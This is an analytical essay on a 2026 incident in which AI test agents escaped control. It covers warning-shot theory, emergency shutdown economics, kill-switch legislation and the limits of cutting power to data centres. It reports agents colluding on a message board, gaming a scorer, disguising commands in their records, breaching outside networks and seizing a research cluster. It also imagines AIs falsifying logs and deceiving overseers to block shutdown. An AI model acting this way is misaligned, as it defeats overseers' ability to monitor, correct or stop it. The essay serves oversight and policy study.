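In that first account, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding test solutions but did not mention the message board or the sighting in May. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. At a security conference on 5 August, staff described the collaboration between agents. The full report followed on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Anyone who drafted a policy in July therefore relied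 on an account that omitted much of what made the incident alarming.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a separate investigation on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and examined events up to 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the following week, when the agents took over part of the company's own network.

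### OpenAI's new emergency rules

OpenAI has added automatic alerts to its monitoring of models' written reasoning. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a simple form of pre-commitment, because indecision now leads to a pause instead of letting the agents carry on. The company has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Eventually, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

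OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this assessment after the incident, knowing what to look for, so the monitoring may do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. Similar monitoring already existed in July, but OpenAI did not run it on these tests. The failure was therefore partly due to where monitoring was used, which is easier to fix than the technology itself.

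OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports a reason besides the incident. OpenAI had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy already committed it to pausing at that point. The company told reporters that the new safeguards, which add about 20% to the computing cost of some training, were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. The earlier commitment may have contributed as much to the pause as the incident did.

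### What governments did

The first responses to OpenAI's admission were proposals. On 23 July, two days after the admission, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives to require "kill switches" in the most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By mid-August, prominent safety experts had signed a public letter asking countries to coordinate the pace of AI development.

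President Trump's main order, issued on 29 September, made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's official term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It changed the wording of official documents but not the safety duties of AI companies.

On the same day, six AI companies signed an accord that did address safety. Its measures include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). But the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The vice president, though, praised the administration's preference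 for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The measures that had taken effect by the end of September were therefore voluntary. They were the accord, OpenAI's own rules, and precautions by other testers, such as the tighter controls AISI adopted after its agents misbehaved in August. The dates don't prove that the incident caused the accord.

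Two earlier government actions were not responses to the break-in by AI agents. Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, but it did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that researchers had found a way round one model's safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality, and the department lifted the controls before the end of June. These controls were the government's most forceful intervention of the summer, yet they followed a research finding, and the actual break-in led to a voluntary accord. The severity of an event may be a poor guide to how governments will respond.

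### Eight conditions for a useful warning

Some AI governance researchers have listed the conditions a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They favour halting the development of superintelligence, so they call a response effective if it places real restraints on AI development. The table applies their conditions to the July incident, and its scores are judgements.

| Condition | What it requires | July incident | Reason |
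|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has to happen | Met | It happened |
| Timely | People still have time to respond | Probably met | OpenAI regained control and withdrew the main model, but AI is improving quickly |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Mostly not met | Nobody was hurt, and few people outside the industry noticed any disruption |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly met | The break-in took days, but the details came out over almost six weeks |
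| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Partly met | Cyberattacks are familiar, but the scale of cooperation surprised even specialists |
| Attributable | People see that AI caused it | Met | Both companies agreed on the cause |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Weakly met | Some people called for limits, others for more AI in defence |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Partly met | A bill appeared within two days, but no government adopted a binding rule |

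Attribution went unusually well, though it depended on OpenAI coming forward. An AI-assisted pandemic would be much harder to trace, because investigators might never learn whether someone had designed the pathogen, let alone with which model.

The low score for impact may matter most. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated, but they cut power for only hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. The July incident resembles the Ukrainian attacks in this respect.

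The backlash condition depends on what people want from a warning. Someone who mainly wants better containment could regard the July incident as a success, since OpenAI strengthened its controls and AI development continued. But researchers told Axios that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A common reply to AI-enabled attacks is that defenders need AI too, and OpenAI's response included giving Hugging Face special access to its cyber models. This may well have been sensible, but it treats a reason to slow AI development as a reason to use AI more widely.

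### Shocks that led to agreements, and shocks that didn't

Earlier disasters offer some evidence about when a shock leads countries to agree on something.

| Shock | Circumstances | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Almost no radiation escaped, and the United States could fix the faults itself | No treaty, but new voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The UN had begun the groundwork, and industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals | Binding Montreal Protocol within two years |
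| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Fallout crossed borders, and an international agency could draft treaties quickly | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Worldwide harm, with a disputed origin | Pandemic Agreement adopted in 2025, after more than five years |

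Agreements came faster where an institution already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments had reasons to cooperate and someone had a solution ready. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mattered after Chernobyl because the Soviet Union was already a member and both sides of the Cold War trusted its experts. Scientists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time the ozone hole made the danger vivid, the UN Environment Programme had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had found profitable alternatives.

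People derived these conditions from the same handful of famous cases that the conditions are meant to explain. Fukushima shows that a severe accident and a trusted agency are not enough. One possible reason is that the conventions adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps.

A shock can also have delayed effects. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. It had little effect abroad until after Chernobyl, when the world's nuclear operators copied it. The July incident might have a similar delayed effect if the voluntary accord grows into something other countries can use. For now, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and the United States and China have strong reasons to compete.

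### The argument over COVID-19

People who doubt that warnings work often cite COVID-19. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next one. Stocks of protective equipment, sewage monitoring and better air filtration would all help.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They argue that even a small chance that such work had started the COVID-19 pandemic should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. Few researchers do this work, so a ban would have caused little disruption. Yet the research largely continued, and the subject became more politically divisive.

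There are good replies to this argument. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so the case shows how governments respond to ambiguous evidence, whereas the evidence from July was unambiguous about AI's role. There was also some response to the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, the Pandemic Agreement was eventually adopted, and scientists produced vaccines in under a year. Still, societies worked hard on the current disaster and neglected to prepare for a possible next one. That pattern is more worrying for loss of control than for pandemics, because people may not survive the first disaster.

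### Whether a shock can help an unprepared world

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a large enough shock would make the world respond sensibly to the danger of AI. They argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attack that people could stop at the last moment, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a much weaker system. People could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they should hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics.

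Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI developers cannot learn from failures the way NASA's engineers did after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Those engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials because they understood every part of the spacecraft. They say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

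OpenAI's investigation went further than this suggests. It found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. It also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training. These findings suggest practical changes, such as rewarding a model for recognising an impossible task and stopping. But Yudkowsky and Soares are still more right than wrong on this point, because the findings describe the conditions in which the agents misbehaved, not the mechanism inside the model, and part of OpenAI's remedy is more training.

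Other writers are more hopeful about using shocks. A crisis usually creates a brief period when the public is alarmed and politicians want something to do, which gives an advantage to whoever has a finished proposal. These writers recommend deciding what would count as a warning, and what response it should trigger, before fear or commercial interest can influence the answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said before July that much stronger action might be justified by stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Such a statement is far more useful if it also specifies the evidence, because otherwise people can agree that the next incident is serious and still disagree about whether it justifies stronger action.

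People who prepare for a warning shot may exaggerate an ambiguous event or, much worse, come to want an accident. They may also prepare badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the shock to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to argue that a minor AI disaster could conceivably lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments were ready to push for one. They too want people to prepare, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on a warning that may never come.

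### Why early attempts may fail

There is also a statistical reason to expect some warnings. An AI system with a harmful aim would presumably act when it judged that it was likely to succeed. While systems are still too weak to succeed, those that judge correctly will wait, so the first to act will tend to be those that overestimate their chances. Such mistakes are plausible because AI abilities are uneven. A system might be excellent at hacking but poor at predicting how people will react.

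Suppose there are 200 systems, each with a 5% chance of success if it tries, and each with a 1% chance of misjudging its odds badly enough to try. If the misjudgements are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^200 ≈ 10%.

In this invented world, people would probably see a failed attempt before a successful one. A system that expected its developers to retrain or replace it might also act early despite poor odds, which would make warnings even more likely.

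However, the 200 systems might be copies of one model that all judge their chances in the same way. The chance that any of them makes an attempt is then just 1%, so people would almost certainly see no warning. Better judgement also weakens the argument, because a system that can estimate its odds accurately waits until they are good. The attempts that people notice come from the less careful systems, so developers who train away what they catch may be left with behaviour they can't see.

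The July agents loosely fit the argument. They weren't trying to seize power, but they misjudged the scorer and kept acting conspicuously for days without gaining anything. Some also experimented with disguising commands in their own records to fool the scorer. The same methods could mislead human investigators, and the next group of agents may try harder to disguise what they do.

### What July changes

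The July incident makes a world with no warnings at all less likely. The misbehaving agents left clear evidence, several companies and outside researchers examined it, and nobody seriously disputes that AI was responsible. The incident killed nobody and cost far less than $100 billion, so it does not count towards the 62% forecast discussed earlier. Warnings can therefore come from events much smaller than the forecasters had in mind.

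The incident is weaker evidence about discontinuity, because the main model was comparable in scale to one OpenAI had already released. A far more capable model might not give itself away as this one did. In August, one of the outside investigators estimated that AI agents would probably be able to keep up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and was unsure whether such a clear warning would come again.

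A warning also helps only if someone notices it, traces it to its cause and acts effectively. If the warning has a 70% chance of coming, and each of these three steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, all four happen 24% of the time. Making the warning certain raises this only to 34%. In July the weak steps were noticing and acting, since a team saw the first signs in May and governments had imposed no binding rules by the end of September.

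The July incident reduces the value of measures designed only for dangers that nobody sees coming, but automatic shutdowns keep most of their value because they also help when people see the danger and hesitate. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will provide some evidence about this. A false alarm will probably stop an expensive training run eventually, and outsiders should watch whether the company keeps the rule afterwards.

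## Legal and institutional analysis of emergency shutdown powers

OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time, but it shut them down more than seven weeks after its staff first saw an agent using the message board. People who have the power to stop an AI system may not use that power in time. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to decide as much as possible before an emergency.

Whoever has the power to order a shutdown is likely to hesitate, because it causes immediate disruption and they would take the blame. If the shutdown works, no disaster follows, and critics can say that it was unnecessary. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws a lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the authority, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. A profitable AI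 system would also have staff, customers and investors who wanted it switched back on, although firing an executive is not much like stopping a rogue AI system.

A capable AI system could add to the hesitation by persuading or deceiving the people in charge, though it has less opportunity if they made the decision months earlier. Gruetzemacher adds that credible containment measures might deter a system from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. That is more speculative, since a system that knows about a trigger may also learn to avoid setting it off.

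### What counts as pre-commitment

An emergency shutdown is a real pre-commitment if the AI system stops when nobody does anything. If the system keeps running until an official orders it to stop, the official has only standing authority. This saves time in working out who is in charge, but the official still has to make the hard decision during the crisis.

Nuclear reactors pass this test. When a reading goes outside its safe range, the reactor shuts itself down, and operators have to justify restarting it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close, but a person has to carry it out until the company automates it. Most so-called "kill switch" laws create standing authority.

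Some pre-commitments are also harder to undo than others. A company can repeal its own rule in an afternoon, perhaps during the emergency the rule was written for. A contract with another company would be harder to escape, and a law harder still.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a catastrophe is under way, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of a shutdown. Doing nothing costs pL on average. If a shutdown always prevents the loss, it is worth ordering when

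pL > C, or p > C/L.

A shutdown may also fail. If it works with probability e, it prevents an average loss of peL, and the threshold rises to

p > C/(eL).

Estimating p is difficult because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that one begins on 1 day in 10,000, and that a detector catches 99% of them but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary days. This sounds like an excellent detector. The chance that a given alarm is real is

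(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%.

Over 10,000 days (about 27 years), the detector would raise about ten false alarms and one real one. The staff would probably have learned to ignore the detector by the time the real alarm came.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a shutdown if the shutdown is cheap enough. The table uses invented costs and a catastrophe that would cause $100 billion in damage.

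| Action | Cost | Threshold if it always works | Threshold if it works one time in five | Does one alarm justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one data centre for a day | $10 million | 0.01% | 0.05% | Yes |
| Stop all of one company's models for a week | $2 billion | 2% | 10% | Only if it is likely to work |
| Cut power to a whole region | $50 billion | 50% | None is high enough | No |

It therefore makes sense to automate the less disruptive actions and require more evidence for the more disruptive ones. If a second, equally accurate detector makes its errors independently of the first and both raise an alarm, the chance of a real event rises from 9% to 99%. But if both rely on activity logs that the AI system can falsify, they may fail together.

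People might also prefer to check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose that checking would reveal the truth, but the delay would lower the chance of a successful shutdown from e₀ to e₁. Acting at once is better if

p(e₀ − e₁)L > (1 − p)C.

The left side is the extra damage that the delay would allow, and the right side is the cost of an unnecessary shutdown. After a 9% alarm, waiting to stop the single data centre is a mistake if the delay lowers the chance of success by even 0.1 percentage points. For the company-wide shutdown, waiting is a mistake only if the delay lowers that chance by at least about 20 points, so a quick check may well be worthwhile.

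The formula becomes much less useful when the possible loss is human extinction. If L is almost unlimited, even a tiny suspicion seems to justify any shutdown, including one that might kill millions by cutting off power. Anyone who sets a threshold in advance has to count those deaths in C and justify the value of p, or officials could use the formula to defend almost any decision.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

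The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

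Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of the following would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
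- a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer the request within five days, it would count as refused.

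Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as one for systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is broader, because only one type of covered incident requires actual harm. This helps safety, since an official could act when a model starts hiding its behaviour, before anyone is hurt. But an official could not issue an order until a covered incident had occurred, even with strong evidence that something terrible would happen the next day.

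The fines would matter less to the largest companies. The maximum is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would be crushing. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The government could also ask a court to intervene, but that would take time.

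The bill would probably not have covered the incident that helped to inspire it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware concludes that an exact repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, and that the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the government and the company could end up arguing over its meaning during an emergency.

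The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies would run fewer dangerous tests if a bad result could lead to a shutdown order. A narrower exclusion could exempt behaviour inside the test but still allow a shutdown order for anything that reaches an outside network.

### Other proposals and their status

The House bill is one of several related proposals. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes among its examples a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. An opinion article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website discusses further proposals, including deadlines of seven days for reporting incidents and 48 hours for the department to notify Congress of the most serious ones.

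As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but no new bill text had followed.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asks a panel of experts to consider a kill switch and independent audits, but does not yet require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month. The headline of Hale's report on the decision, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), quotes the objection that superintelligences built in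 the United States would still overrun Britain. This is a fair point about a switch that works only on British systems, but a weaker argument against being able to stop an AI system running in a British data centre.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Require companies to be able to shut systems down, and let Homeland Security order it | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
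| S. 5417 and Kean's House bill | Require AI kill switches | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Oversee advanced AI and limit state rules | Introduced; sponsors are revising the limits on states |
| California executive order | Have experts study a kill switch and audits | Issued; no shutoff required |
| British kill switch | Create a national shutdown power | Rejected by the government |

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before its term ends in early January. Otherwise, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Its chances may be better there, because Democrats will hold the House majority and Lieu will join the House leadership.

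### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine what would happen if American officials tried to stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. They consider only US authority over sites where advanced models run. These sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

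One proposal arranges the possible responses in six steps, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the system | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and other credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
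| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre hosts | There are many companies to reach, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
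| 6 | Disconnect it from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Officials would need the grid only if every earlier measure had failed. The developer might have refused to act or lost the ability to, the AI might have compromised the developer's systems, or people might not have agreed quickly enough that they had lost control. An ordinary accident would be unlikely to cause all four problems at once. A hostile AI system might deliberately create such a common-cause failure by deceiving executives, falsifying their monitoring and taking over the computers they would use to send the order. Colgan and colleagues say that agents in tests have already used credentials unknown to their operators, and may be able to evade monitoring.

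One example is deliberately less dramatic than a global takeover. A mid-sized company licenses an advanced model, trains it further for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The modified agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It sends its owner false logs. The original developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over it or its hardware.

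H.R. 9917 would not help much here, because the mid-sized company would probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold and the original developer could not carry out an order. This supports the white paper's criticism that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it.

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent's hardware, backup power at the data centre, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. If private companies do not cooperate, the realistic route is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people far away. A court might eventually order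 the disconnection, but perhaps not before the agent had copied itself elsewhere.

The main federal emergency power over electricity is meant to keep power flowing rather than to shut computers down. According to PJM (2024), which runs the largest American grid, the Energy Department can order facilities to be temporarily connected, or electricity to be generated or delivered. Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the department let PJM tell data centres to switch on their backup generators during a cold snap. Such an order reduces demand on the grid but leaves the computers running. Spotlight PA (2026) counts six more of these authorisations between May and July, none of which grid operators had needed to use.

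### What happens when data centres lose the grid

Backup power is a practical obstacle to emergency shutdown. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024.

When a power line failed in July 2024 and the voltage fluctuated, about 60 data centres automatically switched to their own generators to protect their equipment, according to C3 NewsMag's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* puts the lost demand at 1.5 gigawatts. It also describes a 2025 fire that disabled a substation, after which the data centres supplied by the substation used backup power for several days.

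A similar line failure in July 2026 was about twice as large. Syzov (2026), in *A collapsed power line revealed a growing AI data-centre problem* (in Ukrainian), reports that about 3.1 gigawatts of demand, around 3% of the total on PJM's network, disappeared from the grid in roughly 30 seconds. Lights flickered across the region, and the grid took more than ten minutes to settle, but there was no blackout.

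These episodes suggest that disconnecting a data centre from the grid is easy but may achieve little, because generators can keep the computers running. Someone would also have to turn off the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel, which could take days. Disconnecting many data centres at once could destabilise the grid for everyone else. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) argues that regulators should set rules for how data centres behave during such events, for ordinary reasons of reliability. The same rules could require a way to cut off the grid supply and the generators together.

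Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They also say that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Their analysis therefore matters most for a moderately dangerous system in a known place. Such cases may well come first, and officials who fail to stop one will give a more dangerous system time to develop.

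### Matching the response to the incident

Cutting off a whole building is often the wrong response. Feldgoise and colleagues describe several "intervention levels", from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control at that level, which may not be the company that made the AI. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. A network company could block one internet address or many, and a data-centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

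Stopping a criminal who uses a commercial model might require only blocking an account, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing might require several broad actions by different owners. Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, what least disruptive action would stop it, who can take that action, how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. H.R. 9917 provides for confirmation through audits and inspections, but it is written mostly as if the AI company controls the means of stopping the incident. A current list of owners and their emergency phone numbers would be an improvement that would cost little and not need a new law.

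Gruetzemacher reserves circuit breakers for accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow, and escalation for a hostile AI system. People keep each escalation step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Both responses have three classes of severity.

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
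| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing power | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing power, international action |
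| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating cross-border infrastructure | Cutting power and industrial production despite catastrophic side effects |

This agrees with the threshold calculation. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, and wants very strong evidence and the highest political approval before one is used. The exception is an emergency in which the people who control the infrastructure cannot be reached. Operators might then need instructions to shut down without waiting for an order. Such an instruction would be dangerous if lost contact alone could trigger it, because an attacker or a storm could cut communications and set off the disaster it was meant to prevent. It would therefore need to require other evidence of an emergency as well.

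Responders may also not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. OpenAI's staff treated the crash on 4 July as an ordinary fault. In either case, a sensible rule would be to trip a circuit breaker that causes little disruption, and not to reset it until somebody has explained what happened. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends a "safe mode" for diagnosis before systems return to normal.

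### A switch for all advanced AI

Each of these plans would stop a particular system. The Off Switch proposed by Barnett and Scher would let countries stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would have to monitor computing power, secure existing models and agree on how to enforce the rules. Barnett and Scher say the resulting Halt might have to last for decades.

Proponents of the Off Switch want to build it before there is political support for using it, and argue that people who disagree about the danger should still want the option. The argument is persuasive for the machinery, which takes years to build and cannot be improvised in a crisis. But the Off Switch would still be standing authority, because governments would have to agree to use it.

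Barnett and Scher rate the remaining risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low in a world with an Off Switch and Halt. They rate the risk of locking in harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent authoritarian government, as medium. These are their own judgements, and they assume that countries have succeeded in putting the Halt into effect. The proposal looks less safe if one includes the chance of a failed attempt, in which some countries stop and others continue in secret.

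### Abuse of power

A government that can switch off AI systems could use that power against companies it dislikes or to help their competitors. The use of emergency powers over electricity gives some reason for concern. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the Energy Department used its emergency authority to order temporary connections to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan available. State and federal regulators had already found that neither the utility's customers nor grid reliability required the plant. The article calls the order unprecedented. The parties are now in court over who should pay for the losses.

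Officials could stretch H.R. 9917 in a similar way. Its definition of loss of control covers any unintended goal, with no minimum level of harm, and commercial AI agents often do unintended things. The response must be proportionate, the Secretary has to report every order to Congress, and companies can go to court. These are real protections, but none takes effect before the shutdown. A better safeguard would be for each order to expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The government could still act at once, but it would soon have to show its evidence to an independent judge.

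Automatic triggers reduce this danger because an official cannot choose which company to target at the time of a shutdown. However, whoever writes the trigger could still design it to favour a particular company.

### Disruption and sabotage

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown order would interrupt businesses that rely on the affected models. The export controls of June 2026 show how this could happen. They barred only foreign nationals but led Anthropic to cut off every customer. According to Tom's Hardware, access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the controls took effect.

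That episode is also a reason to prepare more precise controls. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, and officials to consider measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. Tested backups at hospitals and utilities would reduce the harm from a shutdown, so a lower probability of danger would be enough to justify one.

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that mandatory kill switches would bring about a disaster. The concern is reasonable if attackers could seize the switch and turn off AI systems that people depend on. But H.R. 9917 would require companies to have a shutdown capability without letting the government trigger it remotely, and any company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn them off. The risk would be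 greater if every company used the same mechanism. It would also be greater if systems stopped whenever they lost a signal, because an attacker would only have to block the signal.

### If the government is slow, captured or absent

A slow government could still use these powers effectively against a system that stays in one place and does moderate damage for weeks, as in the Brown example, but it would be too late in most other cases. In July 2026 the agents went from breaking into Hugging Face to controlling one of OpenAI's research clusters in eight days, about half the time that H.R. 9917 would allow for an incident report. Shorter deadlines would help, but a court order or a meeting of three agencies can easily take longer than an AI system needs to copy itself. Against a fast system, only measures that companies have already automated are likely to work.

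A captured or unwilling government is harder to plan for, because the law may look adequate until someone needs it. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that AI companies, not Congress, must be responsible for safety. An official who shares that view could hold every power in H.R. 9917 and never use any of them. The Off Switch would be even more vulnerable to unwilling officials, since it needs several governments to be willing at the same time.

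Without a working government, nobody can enforce shutdown orders, fines or court rulings, so shutdown has to rely on equipment and private agreements. A developer could contractually require a data-centre operator to turn off both the grid supply and the generators when an agreed alarm sounds. This would deal with the unwilling operator on the fourth rung of the Brown ladder without a judge, provided that the operator honoured the contract and the developer had not disabled the alarm.

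Laws passed by a working government can still help after that government stops functioning, because the equipment companies installed to comply remains in place. H.R. 9917 would leave companies able to shut their systems down, which is worth having, but it would not require a system to stop when no order comes. The most valuable amendment for a world without a working government would require individual data centres to shut down automatically after a severe alarm and restart only with a person's approval.

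## Engineering analysis of ways to stop an AI system that has spread

Shutting down one data centre does little against an AI system that has copies in many others. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes, "There's no single plug to pull." Some copies might run on rented servers, some on hacked office computers, and some in countries that would ignore an American court order. No single owner can switch all these machines off.

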